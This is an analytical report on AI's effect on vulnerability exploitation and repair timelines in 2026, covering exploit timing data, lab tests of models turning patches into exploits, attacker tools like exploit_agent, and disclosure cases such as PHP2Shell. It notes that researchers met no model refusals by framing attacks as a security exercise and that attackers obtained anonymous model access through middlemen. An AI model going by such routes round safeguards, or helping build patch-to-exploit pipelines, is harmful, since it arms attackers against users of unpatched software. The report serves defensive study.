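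The lower median doesn't prove that attackers got faster, either. VulnCheck's list includes flaws of any age, and attackers often use old ones. When the number of new flaws jumps, new flaws make up more of the list, so the median can fall even if attackers are no faster. Counting only new flaws avoids this problem. About 200 flaws came under attack within 31 days of publication in the first half of 2026, compared with 196 in 2024 and 194 in 2025. The count stayed flat while more flaws were published, so a new flaw's chance of early attack fell. Garrity cautions that evidence of attacks often surfaces late, so the 2026 figures may still grow.

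Lbath and colleagues used CISA's catalogue instead and counted only flaws that CISA listed within 90 days of the CVE record. The median time to listing was between 2 and 5 days in every year from 2022 to 2026. The share of these flaws listed on or before the day of the record ranged from 24 to 30 percent, with no trend over those years.

The 90-day limit makes recent years comparable with earlier ones. A flaw published in July 2026 has had only a few months to be attacked, while one from 2022 has had four years. Without the limit, attacks on recent flaws would look faster simply because the slow ones had not happened yet. But the limit also excludes the slow cases that pull VulnCheck's median up to 80 days, so it can hide some kinds of acceleration. If attackers take 80 days to use a flaw that would once have taken them 120, that flaw now counts as a slow case and pushes the median up. The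 steady result therefore shows that the fastest attacks have not become noticeably faster, but it is much weaker evidence about slower ones.

CISA's catalogue is also far from complete. Attackers tried to exploit 61 of VulnCheck's 495 flaws on its decoy machines, and CISA had listed only 12 of those 61.

The security company Rapid7 found that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its listing by CISA fell from 8.5 days in 2024 to 5.0 in 2025. The 2025 figure is still at the slow end of the range that Lbath and colleagues found for every year since 2022. The drop also came before Mythos Preview.

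The negative figure comes from Mandiant, Google's incident response business, and Lbath and colleagues discuss it alongside their own. Mandiant measures the average time from a patch's release to the first attack it observed. This average was 63 days in 2018 and 2019, 5 days in 2023 and an estimated −7 days in 2025. An average can turn negative even if most attackers wait for the patch. In an invented example, attackers hit nine flaws five days after the patch and a tenth flaw 115 days before it. The average is then −7 days, but the median is five days.

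Mandiant's average fell by 70 days, and 58 days of that fall came by 2023, before AI systems were finding vulnerabilities in real software. AI may have contributed to the remaining 12 days, but an increase in zero-day attacks by skilled people would also lower the average.

| Data | Clock starts | Clock stops | Flaws included | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VulnCheck's list | CVE record | Earliest evidence of an attack | Any age | Median fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 in early 2026 |
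| CISA's catalogue | CVE record | CISA's listing | Listed within 90 days | Median of 2 to 5 days every year since 2022 |
| Mandiant's cases | Patch | First attack Mandiant observed | Any age | Mean fell from 63 days to 5 by 2023, then to −7 in 2025 |

There is no sign that public exploit code, which attackers can copy, is appearing sooner. Lbath and colleagues found that it appeared a median of five days after the CVE record in 2026, compared with one or two days from 2020 to 2025.

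### More attacks, but no flood of zero-days

Attackers are using more new flaws, even if they are not using them sooner. Google Threat Intelligence Group counted 141 vulnerabilities that became public and came under attack between January and August 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025. The monthly rate rose by about two thirds, from 10.6 to 17.6.

VulnCheck's count grew much more slowly, by 10 percent from the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026. This is probably because it includes old flaws, whose number doesn't depend on how many new ones researchers publish. Google counts only flaws from the same period, so its count should rise with disclosures, which roughly doubled between January and August.

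Google's analysts attribute the growth to fast, targeted use of severe flaws "rather than a flood of new zero-days", according to The Record's *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month*. A zero-day here is a flaw that attackers exploit before the maker knows of it. This explanation fits VulnCheck's data, in which attacks moved into the weeks after publication, and the multiplier account's prediction that attackers would mostly speed up methods they already use.

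### Do attackers favour flaws that AI found?

VulnCheck had evidence of attacks on 14 (1.3 percent) of the 1,061 vulnerabilities it traced to AI-assisted discovery. It put the rate for all vulnerabilities at 1.4 percent. Garrity concluded that flaws found with AI are not inherently more likely to be attacked.

However, the two percentages measure different things. To get 1.4 percent, VulnCheck divided all 495 flaws added to its list in six months, many of them old, by the number of CVE records published in the same period, which must have been about 35,000. The AI figure is the share of one group of mostly recent flaws that attackers used. A closer comparison might be with the roughly 200 new flaws attacked within a month of publication, about 0.6 percent of the 35,000. By that standard, attackers used AI-found flaws about twice as often as others, but counting attacks on the other flaws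 after the first month would narrow the gap. With only fourteen cases, the true rate for AI-found flaws could also be anywhere from about 0.8 to 2.2 percent.

If there is a difference, it may arise because researchers point AI at the widely used software that attackers also prefer, rather than because of how the flaws were found. Poireault (2026) explains in *Just 1% of AI-Discovered Vulnerabilities Exploited in the Wild* that the list of AI discoveries combines Garrity's record of Anthropic's reports with data from a research group at Berkeley. Attackers had used only one of the 126 flaws from Anthropic's Project Glasswing that had a published CVE record.

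These rates cannot measure how much attackers use AI, because nearly all the flaws on the list come from people who reported what they found. If a criminal uses AI to find a flaw and keeps it secret, it will not appear on the list.

### Six groups in seven days

One of the AI-found flaws that attackers exploited was in BeyondTrust's software, which companies use to give staff and technicians remote access. An autonomous research agent from the company Hacktron AI found the flaw, CVE-2026-1731, which became public in February 2026. Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it within four days of disclosure and five more groups within seven. The attackers used it to get into company networks, where they gained further privileges, stole data and installed malware, including programs that mine cryptocurrency.

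Google's analysts saw the case as proof of how well research agents can find severe flaws when people point them at critical software. The agent's discovery allowed BeyondTrust to repair a flaw that someone else might have found and kept secret, but attackers also learned of the flaw as a result. There is no public evidence that the attackers used AI. Four days is also an ordinary speed, within the 2 to 5 days that Lbath and colleagues found for every year since 2022.

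The speed of the other five groups may matter more. All the measurements above stop at the first attack, so they cover only the fastest attackers. If AI helped slower groups catch up, more groups would attack each flaw in its first week, but those measurements wouldn't change.

### How a patch becomes an exploit

A patch shows an attacker where the flaw was. Suppose a new version of a program adds a line that rejects names longer than 100 characters. Anyone who compares the two versions can guess that the old one mishandled longer names. The attacker no longer has to search millions of lines of code for the flaw, but still has to work out how to get a long name to that part of the program and how to exploit the resulting failure. This also works on closed-source software, but it takes longer because the attacker has to compare compiled programs.

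Developing exploits used to be slow, specialised work. Xiao and colleagues note that the WannaCry worm, which spread worldwide in 2017, struck 59 days after Microsoft released the relevant patch. In 2023, a public exploit for a serious flaw in Citrix's networking products took about two weeks to appear. In an analysis Mandiant published in 2020, attackers took at least a month to exploit 16 of 25 vulnerabilities.

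Xiao and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, tested how much faster AI could turn a security patch into a working exploit. They gave several models 18 security patches for Firefox's JavaScript engine. With each patch, a model got the code change, the component's name, Mozilla's severity rating, and working copies of the engine from before and after the repair. It had no internet access. The testers counted an exploit as successful only if it read a secret from a file the engine should not be able to reach and failed on the repaired version.

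Mythos Preview made the old version crash for 14 of the 18 patches, with the first crash after about 12 minutes. It built its first working exploit in just under an hour and eight in roughly 12 hours. Opus 4.8 built two working exploits, and two other models built one each. These times come from the fastest of three attempts at each stage, so an attacker who made only one attempt would do worse on average.

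Firefox is open-source, so Mozilla's fixes can appear in the public code before the updated browser reaches users. The median wait for these 18 patches was 19 days. An attacker who started when the fix for the first exploited flaw appeared would have had an exploit about 18 days before users could install the fix.

The Windows kernel was harder because Microsoft doesn't publish its source code. Mythos Preview still crashed the system for 18 of 21 patched flaws. For eight of them, it built an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of the machine. The eight exploits cost $15,700 in total, about $2,000 each. The model caused a crash with 13 of the 14 flaws that Microsoft had rated as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. Its full exploits included one for a flaw rated "Exploitation Unlikely".

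Xiao and colleagues conclude that one person could turn a month's patches into exploits in an afternoon, for a few thousand dollars and "with no specialized expertise". Their results support the claim about speed better than the rest of that conclusion. The model failed to build a full exploit for 13 of the 21 Windows flaws, and specialists had prepared the test machines and tools. The Firefox exploits worked only against the JavaScript engine, not the whole browser, and the Windows exploits required an attacker who could already run programs on the machine. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that a real attacker still has to find targets, deliver the exploit and avoid detection.

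In *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026) of Epoch AI dealt with two of these limits by attacking the whole browser and using an open-weight model. They gave GLM-5.3 only the information public when each version of Firefox came out. For all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October 2026, the model built a web page that could read a file from a visitor's computer as soon as the page loaded. Each attack cost about $1,000 in computing, and the fastest took 12 hours.

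For the most recent versions, the published fixes were not enough, and the model had to combine a flaw from a fix with a second flaw that nobody had published. Mozilla repaired the second flaw on 27 October after Epoch AI reported it. The test shows that a model anyone can download can find an unpublished flaw by itself when a patch doesn't reveal everything it needs. But the same approach failed against Chrome, on which Epoch AI spent about $100,000.

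Epoch AI also spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, mostly on preparing a realistic test environment and on early experiments. An attacker would have some preparation costs too, though perhaps different ones. As with the companies' scanning systems, people did the expensive work once, and the model then repeated the attack cheaply. One capable member of a criminal group could build the tool and share it with the others.

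### From chat prompts to exploit_agent

Attackers have been moving towards the same method. In May 2026, Google reported that APT45, a North Korean military hacking group, had sent a model thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse known vulnerabilities and check exploits for them. Google's analysts thought managing so many exploits would be impractical without AI. Other attackers were experimenting with a plugin for Claude that contains more than 85,000 past vulnerabilities collected by a Chinese bug bounty platform. The plugin is meant to help the model read code like an experienced researcher, so it could supply some of the expertise the user lacks.

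By September, one Chinese state group was trying to build an automated pipeline to exploit flaws and carry out the steps that follow a break-in, according to SecurityWeek. Google's 16 November update, *Agentic Threat Activity Crosses a Significant Threshold*, then described attacker activity that closely resembled the laboratory tests. It covered exploit_agent, the tool on an attacker's server that turns patches for web applications into exploits.

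Web applications are a sensible choice for an attacker. Content management systems, such as WordPress, accounted for a third of the exploited flaws that VulnCheck recorded in the first half of 2026. Many of these programs are open source, so the tool can read the patches directly.

The exploit_agent tool fits the autonomy account's prediction, but it alone is not evidence that attacks have become faster overall. A tool on one server shows what its owner could attempt, not how many attackers have something similar or how often they reach a vulnerable site before the site's owner installs the patch.

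### A zero-day with a help menu

The May report contains the clearest sign of AI in a criminal zero-day. Google found that several well-known criminal groups were planning a mass attack on a popular open-source tool for administering computers over the web. Their Python script used a flaw unknown to the tool's maker to get past two-factor authentication, the extra check that many services require after a password. Google told the maker, which fixed the flaw. Google believes this may have stopped the attack before it began.

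The flaw was a logic error. A developer had hard-coded an exception to the rule that every login needs a second check. An attacker still needed a valid username and password, but two-factor authentication is meant to stop people who have stolen those. Like other logic errors, it would probably have escaped a fuzzer.

Google had "high confidence" that the criminals had used an AI model. The script had textbook formatting, an invented severity score, long explanatory notes and detailed help menus. Models often add such notes and menus without being asked, but criminals have little reason to write them for a tool they plan to use in secret. The analysts did not think the criminals had used Google's model, Gemini.

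Such traces are much weaker evidence about who found the flaw. The written report attributes both the discovery and the exploit to AI assistance, but according to CyberScoop's *Google spotted an AI-developed zero-day before attackers could use it*, Google had not yet determined whether AI had discovered the vulnerability. The type of flaw hints that it did, because language models are good at noticing when one piece of code contradicts another, though a person reading the login code could have noticed it too. The case supports the multiplier account if a person found the flaw and a model only wrote the script, and the autonomy account if the model did both with little direction.

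Google withheld the name of the tool and the criminals' identity, so outsiders cannot check the attribution. Google analyst John Hultquist told CyberScoop that the case was "probably the tip of the iceberg". He may be right, but one exploit that nobody is known to have used is too little evidence to tell how many other cases exist.

### Why haven't attacks caught up with the tests?

By late 2026, AI systems had built exploits from patches within hours in tests, but the measured time to attack had barely changed. Lbath and colleagues say public records aren't yet enough to explain why. Attackers may not be using these systems at scale, or the records may not show how they use them.

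**Restraint.** AI companies restrict access to their most capable models and train others to refuse harmful requests, which probably held back some attackers in the spring. This explanation weakened in August, when Z.ai released GLM-5.3. Ament and colleagues met no refusals from any company that hosts the model, but they had described their attacks as a security exercise. Google had also reported in May that attackers were getting anonymous access to paid models through middlemen and automatically created accounts.

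An intelligence agency might save a zero-day for a valuable target, because each use risks revealing it. Criminals have less reason to wait. Hultquist explained in Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* that they have to keep finding new victims to extort, so their best option is to use a zero-day quickly. A criminal group with many AI-built zero-days would therefore probably launch mass attacks that defenders would notice. Such attacks remained rare through the summer, although attackers began trying to exploit a PHP flaw in October before its planned disclosure. Most criminals therefore probably did not have many AI-built zero-days.

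**Delay.** Attackers without access to the restricted models had to wait for open-weight ones, and then needed time to build tools around them. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 scored about where the best closed models had been six or seven months earlier, according to Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*. Most of the attack data end too early to test this explanation:

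| Month in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| April | Selected partners get Mythos Preview |
| June | VulnCheck's exploitation data end |
| Mid-July | The last CVE records in Lbath and colleagues' comparison appear |
| August | Z.ai releases GLM-5.3, and Google's count of exploited flaws ends |
| November | Google reports exploit_agent |

Nearly all of the reassuring measurements therefore describe a period when few attackers could have had a model as capable as the ones in the tests. They show that the first months of Mythos Preview did not bring a wave of faster attacks, but they don't cover what happened after anyone could download a similar model.

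Attackers' use of AI can be hard to detect. The criminals in the May case left obvious traces of it in their script, including notes and an invented score. More careful criminals could delete these, and Google might never know they had used a model. Lbath and colleagues found no source that attributes a measurable share of break-ins to AI agents.

But hidden use of AI does not explain why attacks don't come sooner. An attack on a known flaw the day after disclosure counts as fast whether or not anyone recognises AI's role. Defenders have always missed many attacks, but if the share they miss stayed constant, a trend towards faster attacks would still be visible. Missed attacks could hide the trend only if AI-assisted attacks were harder to detect than others. This is most plausible for zero-days that attackers use quietly against a few targets, since those can take many months to discover.

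Many attackers may not need faster exploits, because a stolen password may get them in without one. Vulnerabilities were the most common starting point for data breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, at 31 percent, according to a summary by the security company Tenable. Most breaches still began in other ways, and AI helps with those too. CyberInsider reported that one criminal using a team of AI agents took less than six hours to build and launch a large operation to steal login details.

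Slow patching also limits how much fast attackers gain from getting faster. The Verizon report put the median time to patch at 43 days, up from 32. If an organisation patches on day 43 and the attacker has an exploit on day 4, as in the BeyondTrust case, the organisation is exposed for 39 days. An exploit on day 1 would make that 42 days, an increase of 8 percent. If the attacker used to need 30 days, an exploit on day 1 would increase the exposure from 13 days to 42. Slower attackers therefore have the most to gain from AI, but the time to first attack doesn't measure their progress.

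Easier routes and delay seem to explain more of the gap than restraint or poor visibility. The attacker with exploit_agent took one of the easier routes, working from patches instead of searching for new zero-days. If delay is the main reason, the time to first attack should start to fall in data from autumn 2026. If easier routes matter more, that time may stay the same for as long as most organisations take weeks to patch, while more groups attack each flaw.

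## Are flaws repaired before someone else finds them?

While a flaw is undisclosed, users depend on the maintainer to repair it before an attacker finds it too. Once it is public, slow patching gives even slow attackers time to use it. AI has greatly increased the number of flaws people find. Supporters of the multiplier account argue that repair is still limited by how fast people can work, and the records partly support them.

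### How long does a fix take?

The Zero Day Initiative buys vulnerability reports from researchers and passes them to software makers, who get 120 days to release a fix. In the 1,417 advisories that Lbath and colleagues sampled, the median time from report to fix was between 96 and 119 days in every year from 2016 to 2026, so neither AI-assisted repair nor the surge in new reports has noticeably changed it.

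That median could easily miss a change, though. It sits just below the 120-day deadline, so many makers may be working to the deadline rather than as fast as they can. It covers only fixed flaws, so reports that makers ignore don't raise it. None of the sampled advisories credits an AI system. In the most recent quarter the median was 148 days, past the deadline and the highest in the series, but that figure is based on only 28 fixes.

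Chrome's public bug tracker shows that Google's engineers have become somewhat faster at fixing flaws reported by outsiders. The median time to a fix was 50 days from 2020 to 2023, 44 days in 2025 and 36 to 45 days in 2026. When a report named an AI system as the finder, the fix took 16 to 26 days, about half as long. Such reports may be easier to act on because they include a test case that crashes the browser, or they may describe more serious flaws, which engineers would fix first.

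Repair time can also stay the same while the number of repairs rises sharply. Microsoft used to fix about 100 flaws a month and fixed 1,415 in October 2026. If each repair took 100 days throughout, the number under way at any time would have risen from about 330 to about 4,700. Microsoft's repair capacity therefore seems to have grown many times over within months, which is evidence against treating human repair as a fixed limit, at least in a company with Microsoft's resources.

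Software makers can also work much faster in an emergency. In April 2026, cPanel, whose software web hosts use to manage their servers, fixed a serious login flaw in about 28 hours, according to its *CVE-2026-41940* (2026). The company counted from when it confirmed a reproducible report, so the figure excludes the time it spent on triage.

### Which reports get fixed?

Lbath and colleagues accounted for unfixed reports by comparing the share of reports fixed in several programmes. One is Patch the Planet, which OpenAI runs with the security company Trail of Bits. Its engineers review AI findings before maintainers see them and help write the patches, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*.

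| Programme | Reports | Share fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Big Sleep, to October 2026 | 87 | 94% |
| Project Zero, 2019 to 2021 | 376 | 93% |
| FuzzingBrain, an AI bug-finding project, to February 2026 | 62 | 58% |
| Anthropic, reviewed by a security firm, to November 2026 | 1,871 | 25% |
| Patch the Planet, to November 2026 | 2,118 | 24% |
| XBOW on HackerOne, to June 2025 | 1,060 | 12% |
| Anthropic, sent directly, to November 2026 | 3,216 | 5% |

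The programmes that sent a few selected reports did far better at getting flaws fixed than those that sent thousands. The programmes also differ in other ways, so the number of reports may not be the reason.

Big Sleep has been reporting flaws since 2024, while Anthropic sent most of its reports in the second half of 2026, so maintainers have had less time to repair the flaws Anthropic reported. The programmes also chose different software. Anthropic's reports went to 680 open-source projects, some of which surely have no paid staff to handle them.

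The reports that Anthropic sent directly may also include more false alarms, because no outside firm had checked them. But false alarms are unlikely to explain the whole gap between 5 and 25 percent. Maintainers fixed 165 of the 3,216 direct reports, so the fix rate for real flaws would reach 25 percent only if about 660 of the reports, or one in five, were real. Security firms confirmed 94 percent of the Anthropic findings they reviewed. Severity probably matters more, since Anthropic gives the firms its most serious findings first.

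Lbath and colleagues therefore don't attribute the differences to how a report arrives. They also point out that maintainers were leaving bugs reported in bulk unfixed before language models existed, such as those syzbot reported in the Linux kernel.

### From 37,966 candidates to 629 patches

Project Glasswing shows where findings are delayed before repair. Anthropic started it in April 2026 to give selected companies and open-source organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview for defensive work. Anthropic also runs its own scans of open-source software and publishes a dashboard that tracks what happens to the findings (Anthropic, 2026).

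| Stage | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate flaws | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 1,900 | 6,376 |
| Confirmed by the firms | 1,726 | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers, with or without review | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 1,451 | 3,635 |
| Patched | 97 | 629 |

Poireault reported that the findings had led to 126 published CVE records by July. By November, the findings had received 230 CVE numbers, some not yet public, and 503 GitHub advisory numbers. VulnCheck's count of 442 CVE records for Anthropic presumably includes work outside this programme.

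Patches or CVE records amount to a tiny percentage of candidates, but that percentage is a poor measure of how fast people repair software. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a candidate as any distinct crash or suspected flaw that Claude produced, before anyone has checked it. Maintainers can also fix a flaw without publishing an advisory.

Most candidates are still waiting for review. Between the two dates, the firms reviewed about 27 findings a day, while the number of candidates grew by about 91 a day. Some of that growth may reflect a wider scope, because the May figures covered only Mythos Preview and the November figures also cover other Claude models. At 27 a day, the firms would need almost three years to review the roughly 28,000 candidates that nobody has reviewed or sent directly, even if no new ones arrived.

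Confirmed flaws also wait to be reported. The firms had confirmed 6,009 findings by November, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reviewed reports. Some of the rest are duplicates. Anthropic attributes the delay in sending others to limited capacity. It also considers how many reports a maintainer already has before sending more, so part of its backlog exists because maintainers are busy.

Maintainers are falling behind on the reports they do receive. The number of reported but unpatched findings tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458, and the share of reports that maintainers had acknowledged fell from 91 to 71 percent. Many of the reports are recent, but that explains only part of the backlog. By 2 November, the 1,596 reports sent by 22 May were all more than five months old. Even if all 629 patches had been for those reports, maintainers would have fixed only 39 percent of them. That maximum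 may be somewhat higher, because Anthropic later found duplicates among its reports.

The funding also favoured finding flaws over fixing them. Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits for using its model and donated $4 million to open-source security organisations. Partners can also use the credits to write patches, but they can't use them to pay volunteers to review those patches.

### Can AI do the repairs?

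If AI can also write and test the patches, people need not remain the bottleneck. Google's CodeMender, an AI agent for repairing software, had contributed 72 security fixes to open-source projects by October 2025. It puts forward only patches that pass its tests for removing the cause of the flaw without breaking anything else. Lbath and colleagues say AI began patching flaws without human intervention that month, four months after it began finding them that way.

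OpenAI's *The defender's window is closing* describes how an emergency effort by more than 250 employees grew into the Defense Factory, a system for fixing flaws in the company's own software. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, wrote all the patches. OpenAI later rolled back 0.53 percent of them, about one in 190.

The system also took over much of the work around the patch. It identified 37 percent of findings as duplicates. It tried to reproduce flaws in running software, after which the false-alarm rate was 0.81 percent. It suggested which team should handle each issue, and the teams accepted 90.6 percent of these suggestions. Agents at OpenAI now do much of the work of confirming a flaw, judging it and finding its owner, the three jobs that HackerOne's chief executive, Sprague, had blamed for slow repairs.

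The rollback rate makes patches look better than they are, however, because engineers roll back a patch only when it causes trouble or they notice that it is wrong. A patch that leaves part of the flaw open can stay in place for years. Lbath and colleagues cite a 2017 study of 4,080 security fixes, about 7 percent of which did not fully remove the vulnerability. Nobody has published the share of incomplete fixes for the Defense Factory, and OpenAI did not say how many fixes it made.

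Other evidence on AI patches is mixed. Linux kernel maintainers merged every patch submitted from PortGPT, an agent that adapts existing fixes to older versions. Writing a new fix is harder. Researchers at the password manager company 1Password, whom Lbath and colleagues cite, reported in August 2026 that AI patches for complex new vulnerabilities often look like fixes but contain defects. A language model that judged patches in a benchmark agreed with a careful human reader 85 percent of the time, so a maintainer who relied on it would wrongly accept or reject some patches.

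Large totals from vendors also need careful reading. SecurityWeek reported more than 70,000 confirmed fixes with OpenAI's security tool, along with 500,000 findings "resolved automatically". A tool can resolve a finding by dismissing it as a duplicate or a false alarm, so only the 70,000 figure clearly refers to repairs.

Unlike most finders, OpenAI also owned the code and could order its staff to drop other work. An outsider has to persuade a maintainer to accept a patch. In Patch the Planet, maintainers had so far fixed only 24 percent of the reported flaws, but they merged 69 percent of the patches they received, so they seem willing to use help with repairs.

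Even in the Defense Factory, people review important changes and check the deployed fixes. This takes far less work than writing every patch by hand, so repair could still get faster. But a maintainer who receives more patches than they have time to review can still slow it down.

### Getting fixes onto machines

AI has done less to speed up deployment. When OpenAI checked its own systems, it found that some patches its engineers had merged were not yet running everywhere. Most organisations have less control over their software than OpenAI does. Lbath and colleagues cite Verizon's finding that organisations had fully dealt with only 26 percent of known exploited vulnerabilities in 2025.

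Attackers can move much faster. On Friday 17 July 2026, WordPress released an emergency patch for a flaw that let anyone take over a standard site. This was apparently the flaw Kues had reported after working with GPT-5.6. Attackers were using it about 90 minutes after the patch came out, according to UT Austin RSOC's *Ninety minutes from patch to attack* (2026). An administrator who waited until Monday to install the update left the site exposed all weekend.

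Automatic updates get patches installed sooner without any AI. Lbath and colleagues cite research on 8.4 million vulnerable computers, in which half the machines had the patch after 27 days if the software updated silently, compared with 41 days if users had to act. When cPanel published its account of the April flaw, it reported that more than 98 percent of its servers worldwide were running a repaired version.

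Organisations have reason to hesitate before installing an update because it may break something. In a study of tools that automatically update the components a program depends on, 3 percent of the security updates stopped the program from building. A company that runs hundreds of programs would have that problem regularly. AI could help by testing updates before installation, but writing patches faster would not by itself speed up deployment. In the earlier invented example, deployment took 30 of the 42 days that remained after AI had sped up everything else the defender did.

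### Why secrecy depends on slow rediscovery

Keeping a flaw secret protects users only if nobody hostile is likely to find it before the fix is ready. RAND put the rediscovery rate at 5.7 percent a year. If rediscovery is equally likely at any time, the chance of it within t days is 1 − (1 − 0.057)^(t/365), or about 1.4 percent over the usual 90 days.

At that rate, a researcher who keeps 100 flaws secret for 90 days can expect someone else to find one or two of them. Publishing immediately would reveal all 100 to attackers, so secrecy is better.

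Suppose AI led people to search so much more that the rate of rediscovery rose fiftyfold. This number is hypothetical, as nobody has measured the real increase. The chance of rediscovery within 90 days would then be 1 − (1 − 0.057)^(50 × 90/365), or about 51 percent. This is less than fifty times 1.4 percent because several people would find some of the same flaws.

| Time kept secret | RAND's rate | Ten times the rate (hypothetical) | Fifty times the rate (hypothetical) |
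|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 0.1% | 1.1% | 5.5% |
| 30 days | 0.5% | 4.7% | 21% |
| 90 days | 1.4% | 13% | 51% |

Anthropic had reported 4,458 findings that maintainers had not patched. At RAND's rate, others would rediscover about 64 of them in 90 days, and at the fiftyfold rate, about 2,300. These totals assume that all the findings are real and equally easy to rediscover. In practice, people search popular software more, and its flaws are often the ones attackers want most.

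RAND's data end in 2016. Echo's comparison of three AI models gives a rough idea of how often separate searches now find the same flaw. On average, an issue found by one model had about a 30 percent chance of also being found by at least one of the other two. That is far above 1.4 percent, but Echo pointed all three models at the same code. Two strangers with AI tools will usually search different programs, or at least different parts of the same program.

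Different teams do sometimes find the same flaw independently. VulnCheck suggested that this may explain why maintainers had fixed some of the flaws in Anthropic's ledger before they got the report. It also described an OpenSSL vulnerability that AISLE had found and fixed well before Anthropic reported it. OpenSSL is encryption software used across the internet, so it is a natural target for anyone with an AI scanner.

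### The PHP flaws of October 2026

A much more dangerous collision involved PHP, the programming language that runs an estimated 70 percent of websites, according to The Next Web. Two flaws, together called PHP2Shell, let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. The flaws were in PHP itself, so even a site whose own code was secure was exposed. They affected versions going back to 5.4.0, released in 2012.

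Three parties reported the same PHP flaw within six weeks, according to Lbath and colleagues. The security company Calif was auditing PHP as part of Patch the Planet when it asked for an urgent meeting with Volker Dusch, a security engineer at the PHP Foundation. Calif already had a small working exploit, according to *Volker Dusch on the PHP RCE Vulnerabilities and Disclosure* (Barnes, 2026). The Hacker News reports that researchers at OpenAI and the security company Wiz also reported the flaws.

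At RAND's rate, the chance of even one rediscovery in six weeks is about 0.7 percent. This case shows that a flaw can remain in heavily used code for over a decade before several finders discover it almost at once. It doesn't prove that the general rate has risen, because people notice a collision over PHP more than thousands of uneventful disclosures. The finders also may not have been fully independent, since Calif was working in OpenAI's programme.

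Discovery may not have been the main problem. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small team of maintainers had known about the bug for two years. If they had recognised how dangerous it was, they could have repaired it before the AI-assisted audits began.

The maintainers planned to disclose the flaws on 22 October, but word got out first.

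| October 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 17 | First reported attack attempts |
| 20 | Details leak; a matching request reaches a security company's decoy server that night |
| 21 | PHP releases emergency fixes at about 14:00 UTC |
| 22 | The original date for disclosure |

A forum user who did not know about the restrictions had broken the secrecy by accident, according to Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean*. Chainguard, which distributes software packages, also shipped the fixes early. Its chief executive argued that reports of attacks justified this. Barnes (2026), in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo*, considered those reports unconvincing and the decision wrong. An early fix protects a distributor's own customers, but it also shows attackers where to look while other users are still waiting for a fix.

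*PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) dates the first attacks to 17 October, three days before the leak. If that is right, attackers either found the flaw independently or heard about it privately. In OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026), the first request that matched the exploit came only after the leak, about 16 hours before the fix.

Accounts of what happened next differ. Arghire reported "mass activity" soon after the patches came out, and the headline of Ferreira's article describes the exploit as ravaging servers. OffSeq recorded only nine source addresses on its decoy servers in the first 48 hours. The decoys recorded attempts but could not be broken into, so they don't show how many attacks would have worked.

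Getting the fix onto servers remained a problem after the emergency release. PHP published new releases for versions 8.2 to 8.5 and repaired source code for three older versions, but many servers run even older software. Barnes notes that PHP fixes also take longer to reach servers than browser updates do to reach users. A site owner often has to wait for a hosting company or a Linux distributor to package the fixes.

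The more people know about a flaw, the harder it is to keep secret. In *PHP2Shell*, Moussouris (2026) compares the case to a flaw in the internet's address system that many software makers had to repair together in 2008, and expects many more disclosures involving several parties as people use AI to audit the same widely used code.

### Should AI-found bugs be secret at all?

Lbath and colleagues report that the Linux kernel's maintainers have changed their rules and now ask anyone who finds a bug with a language model to treat it as public. The maintainers presumably reason that if one person can find a bug with a model, others can too. A public report also lets more developers work on the repair and saves others from reporting the same bug again.

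Under the rule, attackers also learn of bugs they would never have found themselves. Even at the hypothetical fiftyfold rate, about half of all flaws would not be rediscovered within 90 days. Secrecy is most useful when the maintainer can repair the flaw within days, since the chance of rediscovery in a week would be only 5.5 percent at that rate. If the repair takes months, the chance of rediscovery grows while users remain exposed.

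Kernel developers left nearly three quarters of syzbot's reports unfixed after 90 days, although many of the reported bugs did not affect security. If they fix AI-found bugs at a similar pace, a 90-day secrecy period would often end before the bug was fixed. A project that fixes most flaws within a week could lose much more by adopting the same 90-day rule.

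## What measurements would tell the two accounts apart?

Most of the evidence so far comes from comparing companies, models or periods, which mixes the AI's contribution with its users'. A controlled trial could separate the two by giving several groups the same software to search, with the same limits on working time and computing, and counting the vulnerabilities that maintainers or independent reviewers confirm.

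### A four-way trial

The trial needs at least four groups: experts without AI, AI without people, beginners with AI, and experts with AI. Suppose each person gets 40 hours, each AI system gets $1,000 of computing, and groups with both a person and AI get both. The table gives two invented outcomes.

| Confirmed flaws | Outcome A | Outcome B |
|---|---|---|
| Expert alone | 2 | 2 |
| AI alone | 8 | 1 |
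| Total if they work apart | 10 | 3 |
| Expert with AI | 10 | 12 |
| Gain from working together | 0 | 9 |

In outcome A, the expert adds only the two flaws they would have found without the AI. The AI finds the other eight with or without the expert, as the autonomy account predicts. In outcome B, the expert and the AI each find few flaws alone, but together they find nine more than they would separately, as the multiplier account predicts.

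Telling the two outcomes apart requires results from the group in which AI works alone. Comparing an expert's results before and after getting AI is not enough, because a rise from 2 to 10 looks much like a rise from 2 to 12.

The beginners' results are most informative in outcome B. If they also find 12 flaws with AI, the AI needs a person but not a skilled one, which counts against the multiplier account. If they find only two or three, finding all 12 depends on expertise.

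Adding the separate scores gives the right total only if the expert and the AI find different flaws. If one of the two flaws the expert finds is also among the eight the AI finds, they find only nine different flaws working separately, so finding ten together is a gain of one.

The trial would need many experts, because individuals differ widely. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing* (Lin, Jones and colleagues, 2025), ten professionals searched the same university network, and each made between 3 and 13 valid findings. With only one expert in each group, a difference in talent could easily be mistaken for an effect of AI. Having each person search some programs with AI and others without it would reduce this problem.

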